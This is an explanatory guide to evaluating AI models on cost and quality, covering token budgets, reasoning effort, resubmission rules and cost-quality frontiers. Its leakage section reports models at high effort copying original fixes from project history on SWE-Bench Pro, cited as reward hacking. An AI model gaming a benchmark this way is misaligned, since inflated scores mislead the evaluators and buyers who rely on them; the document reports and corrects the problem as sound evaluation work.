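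| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

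Terminal-Bench scores gained little from the larger budget, mostly because it was only 37% larger. Measured per tenfold increase in budget, they rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to Terminal-Bench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while its median limit is 15 minutes. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

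To decide whether a curve was still rising at the end, McFadyen and colleagues took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (s(cap) − s(cap / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

A model counted as having plateaued if its score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the token budget. By that measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens.

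The differences seem to depend on whether a model can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try out an exploit and correct its mistakes, but it has no way to test medical advice. The study used only one scaffold, though, and a different one might lead to higher scores on HealthBench.

### Why small budgets understate newer models

Suppose an old model can solve only tasks that take up to 1 million tokens, while a new one can also solve tasks that take 10 million. A test with a limit of 1 million tokens would give them the same score.

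McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs, rose on all six benchmarks they analysed, which excluded a cybersecurity test with only one task. Reliability, how often a model solved the tasks within its reach, rose on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. Newer models used significantly fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

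A low token budget cuts off long tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A higher budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. On AISI's hacking challenges, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

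Models' ability to benefit from much larger token budgets seems to be recent. In cybersecurity tests since November 2025, AISI has found that new models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Tillman (2026) observes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving beyond the most computation they ever used on a task in training. But MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined. A plateau in last year's models is therefore weak evidence that the same budget is enough for this year's, but there is no reason to think that a larger budget always helps.

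### Feedback and resubmission

The rules for submitting answers can matter as much as the budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as a success if any was correct. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct, while in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Software ended a run when three submissions in a row were essentially the same.

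Resubmission raised the average score on every benchmark, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, further attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were wrong and 9.3 when it wasn't. This feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

The scores without feedback are still generous, because a model got credit for a correct answer even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Marking only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Because the study counts the best answer so far, its curves can never fall, even if longer runs sometimes make the final answer worse. A user who can't tell which submission is right should expect a lower score than the study's.

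Scores also depend on whether a model spends its budget on one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs produced at least one correct answer 61% of the time, compared with 42% for a single run that used the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath, the difference was only 3 percentage points, and three of the newest models did better with one long run.

Published results often leave these rules out. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, including model announcements and leaderboards, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not give the number of submissions allowed.

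### What higher effort buys

Most customers control spending through the reasoning-effort setting, not a token limit. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at up to five effort levels each on AIME problems, GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Five of the six researchers are affiliated with Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. Together AI earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has no obvious incentive to find that high effort wastes money, but it does compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are in the study.

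Higher effort usually raised the scores, though not at every step. These are the shares of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that four of the models solved:

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 29% | 36% | 37% |

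A test of Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort alone would have missed 18 points that the model could gain with reasoning turned off.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level, xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. Chance alone could easily explain this drop, because each agent task ran only once per level. If both settings solved each task 80% of the time, one run of each would show, on average, losses on 16% of tasks and gains on another 16%. A split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance more than half the time. Time limits may also have contributed, since Terminal-Bench stops a run after a set time and higher effort usually takes longer.

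Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the losses "observed reversals", not proof that higher effort made the model worse at those tasks. To check, they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost twelve tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh, but they report that losses in these repeated runs occurred at rates comparable to chance. There is therefore good evidence that a higher setting doesn't guarantee success on every task a lower one solved, but only weak evidence that xhigh is worse than high.

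The evidence on cost is much stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. On Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Its runs grew from about 15 model calls to 28, which raised input charges alone from $0.17 to $0.60.

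Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning effort level, it made an average of 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low". Reasoning tokens cost less at "none", but input cost about twelve times as much as at "low", and the total cost was 4.6 times as high.

The value of more reasoning effort also varies by model and task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used models to mark 200 proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 84% of the time at both its default setting and high effort, but the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. An analyst who tested Gemini only at high effort would have plotted it at four times the necessary cost. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest. On a medical benchmark in *Truncated Reasoning Under a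 Budget* (2026), Luna scored 53.4% at low effort with 331 output tokens per question and 53.0% at high effort with 924.

### Benchmark leakage at high effort

Part of the apparent gain from higher reasoning effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from copying. The benchmark uses real software problems that programmers have already solved, and its standard files include the project's history, where an agent can find the original fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh.

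Sun and colleagues made a corrected version of the benchmark without the history and with restricted internet access. Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%, while its score at low effort barely changed, from 61% to 59%. The apparent 16-point gain from raising the effort from low to xhigh disappeared. With 44 tasks and one run each, a real gain of several points could still have gone unnoticed.

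All eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version at their highest setting, and the drop was statistically significant for five. More effort still raised some scores. Kimi K3 rose from 55% at low effort to 70% at its maximum, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 55% to 73%. Tasks solved at every effort level still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest one with reasoning on.

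Other groups have found the same leak. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro solutions. (Jain's employer, Cursor, sells a coding tool.) The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar correction and warns that copies of the benchmark in Harbor, a widely used registry, may still have the problem. McFadyen and colleagues loaded the benchmark through Harbor, so copied fixes may have raised the SWE-Bench Pro scores they report too.

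An agent that copies a fix might have solved the task anyway, so not every copied answer is a false success. But copying increased with effort, so it distorts the shape of the curve as well as its height. An analyst should read some of the runs at the highest setting before treating a rise in score as a benefit of spending more.

### Raising effort only after a failure

Sun and colleagues also evaluated a policy that starts at the lowest effort with reasoning on and retries at the highest level only if the first attempt fails. They calculated its results from existing runs and counted the cost of both attempts. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy lowered costs for four models and raised them for four. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate there rose from 83.0% to 88.6%,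 and its cost fell by 17%.

The policy matched or beat the highest effort level's success rate in every case, as it had to, because the calculation counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. The calculation also assumes a perfect way to detect failures, because the benchmark's own grading decided when to retry. When the models instead had to choose an effort level from the task description, they did not consistently beat random choice.

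The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer comparison, with two attempts for every policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

None of the three policies dominates another. Raising the effort after a failure comes within about 3 points of two high-effort attempts and costs 37% less. That is a good deal for software with reliable tests, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the first answer was wrong. Switching to a different model after a failure, instead of raising the effort, works the same way.

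### How to set up the comparison

An analyst should test each model on the same tasks and scaffold at several effort levels, including the lowest and highest that a buyer might use. "None" and "low" should be separate points, since either can be cheaper or score higher. Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models, so the analyst should compare measured costs and scores. If money is short, testing three levels on fewer tasks is usually better than testing one level on all of them, as long as enough tasks remain to tell the models apart.

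Every model should also get the same wide range of budgets. Budgets evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale work well, such as 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens per task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives every agent a target of 100 million tokens per task, runs five sessions and records each scored submission with the tokens used so far. As in the AISI study, the same runs also give the analyst scores at smaller budgets. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents should ideally know their budget. If they do, each budget needs its own runs.

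A model with a 10-million-token budget may solve an easy task with 50,000 tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore reports the tokens and dollars its models used alongside the limits. The cost axis of a frontier should show the realised cost, not the limit. Equal token limits also don't mean equal dollar limits, because of the differences between list price and realised cost described earlier.

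The report should state every rule that can end a run or affect its score:

- the limits on tokens, model calls, time and money
- the number of submissions, and which one counts
- the feedback the model receives after a submission
- the treatment of runs that reach a limit

Budget limits can decide the result of a comparison. In Sun and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro test, a correct solution that cost more than $5 counted as a failure, following the benchmark's own rules. This can lower the score of an expensive setting even when its solutions are correct. The analyst should therefore report how many runs reached each limit. If a third of one model's failures are timeouts and another model has none, the comparison partly measures speed.

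Finally, the analyst should mark every curve that was still rising at the largest budget, for example with an arrow at its last point, and report its final score as a minimum, such as "at least 85%". With 100 tasks run once each, a single extra success over the last doubling of the budget already counts as 3.3 points per tenfold increase under the AISI study's rule, so small tests need repeated runs before the analyst can call a curve flat. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. A buyer who will never spend more than $1 per task doesn't need to know where the curve levels off and can compare the models at budgets up to $1.

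## Drawing the frontier of cost and quality

Once every configuration has a cost and a quality score, finding the frontier takes one sort and one pass down the list. The frontier can then be drawn using only the tested configurations or also allowing random mixtures of them, and this choice often changes which configurations are on it.

### The algorithm

1. Sort the configurations from cheapest to most expensive. If several cost the same, put the one with the highest quality first.
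2. Keep the first configuration and note its quality as the best so far.
3. Go down the list. Keep each configuration whose quality is higher than the best so far, and update the best. Drop the others.

Only an option that costs the same or less can dominate a configuration, and sorting puts all such options above it in the list. It is therefore enough to compare the configuration's score with the best score above it, rather than with every score above it.

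The Princeton leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard* has two kinds of ties. GPT-OSS-120B solved 8.89% of the tasks in two runs, one costing $2.05 and the other $2.79. The algorithm drops the more expensive run. In two other runs, the same model solved 11.11% for $4.21 each. Neither of these runs dominates the other, so both belong on the frontier. Step 3 therefore needs an exception for an exact duplicate of the last configuration kept. It is best to sort on unrounded figures, because rounding to the cent can create false ties.

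The four configurations from Moon's study of contest mathematics problems can illustrate the method, although 30 problems are too few for a verdict on the models:

| Configuration | Mean cost per call | Accuracy | Best accuracy so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no effort setting | $0.0232 | 93.3% | none | keep |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no effort setting | $0.0700 | 91.3% | 93.3% | drop |
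| Claude Sonnet 5, high | $0.0803 | 92.7% | 93.3% | drop |
| Claude Fable 5, no effort setting | $0.2158 | 100% | 93.3% | keep |

Terra and Fable 5 remain on the frontier. Sonnet 5 at high effort was more accurate than Sonnet 5 with no effort setting, so it is off the frontier only because of Terra. If Terra had solved 27 problems instead of 28, its accuracy would have been 90%, and all four configurations would be on the frontier.

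A dominated option may still be worth having for a property the chart omits, such as speed or the ability to run on the buyer's own servers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, would keep such an option only if that property has been measured separately. Plotting the dominated options in grey lets readers judge for themselves.

### The staircase

The staircase shows the best tested quality available at each budget. For a budget b, its height is

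F(b) = the highest q(x) among configurations with c(x) ≤ b

In Moon's example, nothing is available below $0.0232 per call, which is Terra's cost. From there the line stays flat at Terra's accuracy of 93.3% until it reaches Fable 5's cost of $0.2158, where it rises straight up to 100%. A buyer with $0.15 per call gets the same accuracy as one with $0.03, because no tested configuration in between is more accurate than Terra.

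Many charts join the frontier points with sloping lines. A sloping line implies that a buyer can get any combination of cost and quality along it, which is true only if the buyer can mix the two options at its ends.

### Random mixtures and the convex hull

Suppose a company sends a random share p of its queries to Fable 5 and the rest to Terra. Its average cost and accuracy are then

cost = (1 − p) × $0.0232 + p × $0.2158

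accuracy = (1 − p) × 93.3% + p × 100%

If half the queries go to each model, the average cost is about $0.120 and the accuracy is about 96.7%. As p, the share of queries sent to Fable 5, rises from 0 to 1, cost and accuracy move along a straight line from Terra to Fable 5, and accuracy rises by about 0.35 percentage points for each extra cent. AI Snake Oil's *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, from a blog by Princeton researchers, gives this as the reason for drawing a hull around the results of coding agents.

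With more than two options, the upper edge of the convex hull joins those that no mixture can beat. To find it, start at the cheapest option on the staircase. For each more expensive option on the staircase, calculate

slope = extra quality / extra cost

Draw a line to the option with the steepest slope, then repeat from there until the line reaches the highest quality.

A hypothetical fifth option that costs $0.15 per query and is 95% accurate shows how the hull can differ from the staircase. The option is on the staircase because Terra is less accurate and Fable 5 is more expensive, so neither dominates it. But it lies below the hull, because accuracy rises by only 0.13 percentage points per extra cent from Terra to the new option, compared with 0.35 from Terra to Fable 5. Sending 66% of queries to Fable 5 and the rest to Terra would also cost an average of $0.15 per query and would be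 97.7% accurate. To reach 95% accuracy, the company would need to send only a quarter of its queries to Fable 5, at an average cost of $0.071 per query.

Ranking options by a weighted sum, such as accuracy minus a fixed penalty per dollar, would never put the invented option first. The mixture of Terra and Fable 5 costs the same and is more accurate, so its weighted sum is higher. That sum is an average of the two models' sums, so at least one of them must also beat the invented option. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums can miss frontier points in this way, but adds that frontiers for language models tend to be convex anyway, because random routing between any two models can reach every point on the line between them.

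That fairly describes what a buyer could achieve by mixing models, but the tested options alone can form a more jagged frontier. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, call a frontier option "supported" if it would rank first at some penalty per dollar. Terra and Fable 5 are supported, but the invented option is not.

### When mixing is legitimate

Mixing suits a company that handles many similar queries and cares about the average result, because the coin toss has little effect on the total at that scale. If a fair coin toss sends each of 10,000 queries to Terra or Fable 5, the expected bill is about $1,195, and the tosses add a standard deviation of about $10. Over ten queries, the expected bill is $1.20, and the standard deviation from the tosses is $0.30, or 25% of the expected bill.

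Mixing models does not help with a single important task. Someone with one contract to check will get either Terra's answer or Fable 5's, and the 96.7% average describes neither. Mixing also fails if the cap applies to each type of query. If the average cost of every type must be no more than $0.15, the company cannot use Fable 5 at all, even though the mixture's overall average is within the limit. The invented option would then be a sensible choice despite being below the hull.

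Mixing two models has less obvious obstacles too. A school that uses a model to mark essays may not want to give some pupils a better marker at random. Running two models also means maintaining two sets of prompts and perhaps two contracts. Mixtures of two options lie on a straight line between them only when both axes are averages over tasks. A mixture's median cost or Elo rating may not lie on that line, so a hull drawn through medians or Elo ratings may include combinations that nobody can obtain.

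A random mixture is the simplest way to combine two models, because it ignores which queries are hard. A well-designed combination can therefore do better than the hull.

### The point at zero cost and zero accuracy

Some charts start the hull at a point with zero cost and zero accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues include this point on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because a buyer can choose not to use an agent. A buyer can also use an agent for only some queries. Giving half the queries to Terra and leaving the rest unanswered would cost an average of $0.0116 per query and solve 46.7% of all queries.

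Adding this point can remove the cheapest model from the hull. Suppose another invented model costs $0.02 and solves 40% of the problems. No other model is cheaper, so it is on the staircase. But the line from zero to Terra is at about 80% at $0.02, so sending most problems to Terra and skipping the rest would solve about twice as many for the same money.

Starting the frontier at zero cost and zero quality, the result of answering no queries, makes sense if an unanswered query does no more harm than a wrong answer. A customer-service department that must answer everyone can't use this starting point. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing costs nothing and scores 25% on average, so the frontier should start at zero cost and 25% accuracy.

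### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The 2025 paper on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) draws frontiers for nine benchmarks in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on these benchmarks in 21,730 agent runs. Three benchmarks involved web navigation, three scientific research, two programming and one customer service. The models ranged from the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash to the expensive Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers ran three of them at two reasoning levels.

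The same software ran the agents, counted their tokens and applied prices from September 24, 2025. Researchers had previously tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so a frontier drawn from published results would have mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds. But testing was expensive, so most configurations were run only once.

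On average, less than a third of the tested models were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven frontiers, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on four each. DeepSeek R1 was on none. Opus 4.1 was on one of eight frontiers, both with and without high reasoning effort, and had no result on the ninth.

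These counts come from the hull, with the zero point included. The staircase would probably have kept more models, because it doesn't exclude a model that is beaten only by a mixture of others. Gemini 2.0 Flash's strong showing also reflects its low price more than its ability. The cheapest option is always on the staircase, however badly it performs, and it usually has a good chance of being on the hull too.

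Raising a model's reasoning level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. When such a run also costs more, it is off the frontier. Across different models and settings, though, accuracy rose with token use on six of the nine benchmarks.

The scaffold also mattered a great deal. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold dominated it, costing about a ninth as much ($171) and scoring about two percentage points higher in accuracy. The paper's comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, however, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

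The leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page allows a cleaner comparison, because it lists the same models with each scaffold:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3%, $271 | 36.3%, $237 |

GPT-5 was cheaper and more accurate with the SeeAct scaffold than with Browser-Use. Sonnet 4 scored 3.3 points higher with Browser-Use, but at more than six times the cost. Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. Testing only one scaffold would have produced a different frontier.

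The researchers also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so in most cases neither scaffold dominated the other.

### The live leaderboard since 2025

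HAL's models are now dated, and some later entries have already changed the frontier. CORE-Bench Hard was the one benchmark where Opus 4.1 without high reasoning effort made the cost frontier, solving 51.1% of the tasks for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold has since solved 77.8% for $87, which is 27 points more for about a fifth of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, at 62.2% and $68, also dominates Opus 4.1, the old leader.

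Much of the improvement came from the scaffold, Claude Code. With other scaffolds, Opus 4.5 solved at most 42.2% of the tasks and cost between $112 and $169. But Claude Code didn't help every model. Opus 4.1 solved 42.2% of the tasks with it, fewer than in its best run with another scaffold.

Manual checking raises Opus 4.5's score from the automatic 77.8% to 95.5%, but a chart should use the automatic score unless someone checks the other entries by hand too. Otherwise, only Opus 4.5's score would be corrected.

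The live pages also show how much the choice between staircase and hull matters. On CORE-Bench Hard, the algorithm keeps nine of the 49 entries, while the leaderboard marks only three as Pareto optimal. One of the six it leaves out is Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code. No tested entry dominates it, but the page for *Claude Code* lists it as off the frontier because a mixture of two other entries does better. Giving three-quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to the much cheaper DeepSeek V3.1 would cost the same $68 and solve 63.2%, one point more than Sonnet 4.5. Each task is worth 2.2 points, so one more success would have put Sonnet 4.5 on the hull.

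The leaderboard's page for *SeeAct* has a clearer case. It lists o4-mini at low effort, which solved 31.7% of the Online Mind2Web tasks for $162, as off the frontier. No cheaper model did better, so it is on the staircase. But GPT-5 solved 42.3% for $9 more, and giving a few of GPT-5's tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash would lower the cost to $162 and still solve 41.6%. Most buyers would be right to ignore o4-mini, whichever definition of the frontier they prefer.

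Some of these costs may be overstated. According to a notice of October 5, 2026 on the Online Mind2Web page, the software counted some model responses twice. The error exactly doubled the reported costs of some models and left others correct, and the team has not yet recalculated them. The ninefold gap could be as small as 4.6-fold, if only Sonnet 4's cost is doubled, or as large as 18-fold, if only GPT-5's is. GPT-5 with SeeAct would dominate in either case, but the rest of the frontier is less certain. If the error affected o3 with SeeAct but not GPT-5, o3 would cost $129 instead of $259 and would join the frontier with its 39% accuracy.

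The leaderboard also ignores discounts for cached input, so its dollar figures are better for studying how frontiers work than for planning a budget.

### A frontier with current models

Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page has results for newer models. The benchmark follows code quality through 196 checkpoints in 36 programming problems, and the page gives three solve rates, labelled strict, iso and core. These are the four top-ranked configurations, sorted by cost per checkpoint. The OpenAI models used the Codex scaffold and Opus used Claude Code:

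| Configuration | Cost | Strict | Iso | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | $0.99 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | $1.33 | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | $3.84 | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | $3.87 | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |

Each measure gives a different frontier among these four. On the core rate, Opus 5.5 dominates the other three. On the iso rate, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are on the frontier. On the strict rate, Sol drops out and both versions of GPT-6 Astra join Opus 5.5. Astra at medium effort is on the frontier only because of one extra checkpoint out of 196.

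A chart of any one of these measures could be accurate and still mislead readers about the models. As with task weights, the analyst should choose the measure in advance and say so if another reasonable measure gives a different frontier.

### Finding a frontier without testing everything

The number of configurations grows quickly when a workflow uses different models for different roles, such as planning and solving. Nine candidates for each of three roles give 729 possible assignments. Testing each model alone isn't enough, because one model's output becomes another's input.

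Xie and colleagues developed a method for choosing what to test next. It alternates between searching for higher quality and searching for lower cost, using all the results so far. An assignment that is expensive to use is also expensive to test, so the quality search weighs the likely improvement against the cost of another batch of queries. After each batch, the method recommends a frontier. To avoid recommending assignments that did well by chance, it lowers each quality estimate and raises each cost estimate by one standard deviation before checking for dominance.

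The researchers tried the method on eight sets of results that already covered every assignment, up to 1,681 in one set, so they knew the true frontiers. It generally found a substantial part of the frontier for about 10% of the cost of testing everything, and most of it for 30%. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, it found 89% of the frontier for about 10% of the cost, with no false entries. Coverage varied between benchmarks, and the method doesn't guarantee finding every frontier point. Options below the hull are particularly hard to find, because the quality search works roughly like a weighted sum.

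Testing every configuration is simpler when there are only ten or twenty. A search like this is worthwhile when the full test would cost more than the analyst can afford, but the report should call the result an estimated frontier and state how many configurations went untested.

### Linear and logarithmic cost axes

Costs on Online Mind2Web range from $5 to $1,610. On a linear axis, both Gemini 2.0 Flash entries are almost on the left edge and hard to tell apart. A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, separates them. Using a logarithmic axis does not change which entries dominate others, because logarithms preserve the order of the costs.

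Plotting cost on a logarithmic axis affects the hull. On that axis, the point halfway between Terra and Fable 5 is at $0.071, and a straight line between them would show 96.7% accuracy there. A mixture of the two that costs $0.071 is 95.0% accurate. An option with 96% accuracy at that price would therefore beat every mixture of the two but appear below the straight line. The analyst should calculate the hull from the dollar costs and draw the mixtures as a curve. A logarithmic axis also can't show zero, so the chart would omit the option of not using an agent, which costs nothing.

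A linear cost axis is better for showing how many dollars extra quality costs, and a logarithmic one is better for showing options with very different prices. When costs differ a hundredfold, publishing both versions is reasonable.

### Cut axes

Fable 5 appears three times as high as Terra on a quality axis that starts at 90%, but only 7% higher on one that starts at zero. Starting the axis above zero can be useful when all the options score well and a few points matter, but a reader who doesn't notice may think the expensive model is far better.

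AI Snake Oil's 2024 analysis of coding agents handled axis ranges well. The main chart began at 70% to make small differences visible, and the appendix repeated it with complete axes to show the wide range of costs more clearly. HAL's charts use different quality scales for different benchmarks, as noted in the caption, so a steeper line on one chart doesn't necessarily represent a larger gain.

### Separate or pooled benchmarks

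An analyst with several benchmarks can draw a frontier for each or combine them in one chart. Pooling can remove a model that is on every separate frontier, as in this invented example:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Total cost, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10, 40% | $400, 42% | $410, 41% |
| Y | $20, 60% | $300, 40% | $320, 50% |

X is cheaper than Y on the first benchmark and more accurate on the second, so it is on both frontiers. In the pooled results, Y costs less and scores higher, so it dominates X.

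Adding up costs also lets expensive benchmarks dominate the total. In HAL, an average evaluation cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web navigation. A simple total would depend almost entirely on web navigation, even if both benchmarks counted equally in the quality score. Missing results also distort totals. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, so its total would look much too low beside the others.

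Separate charts for each benchmark are the safer default. A pooled chart is useful for a buyer who needs one model for a known mix of work, if it weights both costs and scores by that mix. If 90% of the buyer's tasks resemble the first benchmark, the analyst should weight both its cost per task and its score at 90%.

### Old models

Whether to include old models depends on the purpose of the chart. A chart of progress over time should keep them, with the prices at the time, because removing them would hide how the frontier moved. A buyer's chart should include only models that are still sold, at current prices.

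Removing a dominated model never changes the frontier, but removing a frontier model can bring dominated models back onto it. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.6 Terra, both Sonnet 5 configurations in Moon's example would return to the frontier. If Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest option in the Online Mind2Web results would cost $162 instead of $5. The analyst should therefore remove unavailable models before running the algorithm and put the date of the prices on the chart.

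## Adding retries, cascades and routers to the comparison

The options in the earlier charts mostly send each task to one model or agent. Simple combinations can do better. A model that fails a programming problem may solve it on the next attempt, and a cheap model can answer the easy queries and leave only the hard ones to an expensive model. These combinations can reach points above the convex hull because they use information about the query or the answer, whereas the mixtures that form the hull pick a model at random. The combinations are also easy to build, so a developer who says that an elaborate agent is worth its price should compare it with them as well as with a single model call.

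The common kinds are:

- A retry runs the same model again when a check, such as a set of tests, rejects its answer.
- Escalation passes a rejected task to a more expensive model. Raising one model's reasoning effort after a failure, described earlier, works the same way.
- A cascade sends every query to a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one if confidence in the answer is low.
- A router chooses one model for each query before any model has answered.

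### Simple baselines on HumanEval

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared three simple strategies with published coding agents on HumanEval's 164 problems. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still a good template. Each problem included a few example tests that an agent could run, and separate tests determined the agent's score.

The retry strategy called GPT-4 up to five times, until a program passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5. The escalation strategy started with the small Llama 3 8B and moved through GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to GPT-4 each time a program failed. Among the agents, LDB debugs its programs step by step, Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed before trying again, and LATS explores several alternative solutions. The figures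 are averages over five runs:

| System | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as debugger) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

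Warming came within 0.1 points of the most accurate agent, a difference of less than one problem, at 39% of its cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. A single call to GPT-4 dominates both LATS and Reflexion. But LDB with the cheaper debugger, another agent, cost less than warming and is on the staircase.

Escalation cost 86% less than a single call to GPT-4 but was 4.6 points less accurate. Some wrong programs from the cheap models passed the example tests, so those problems never reached GPT-4.

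Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its own agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. They left open whether debugging and reflection help on harder tasks, such as the software repairs in SWE-bench.

### Comparisons at equal cost since 2024

Later evaluations, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, adopted the cost axis more readily than they adopted the simple baselines. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) cites the 2024 paper as its reason for recording each task's cost and plotting it against accuracy.

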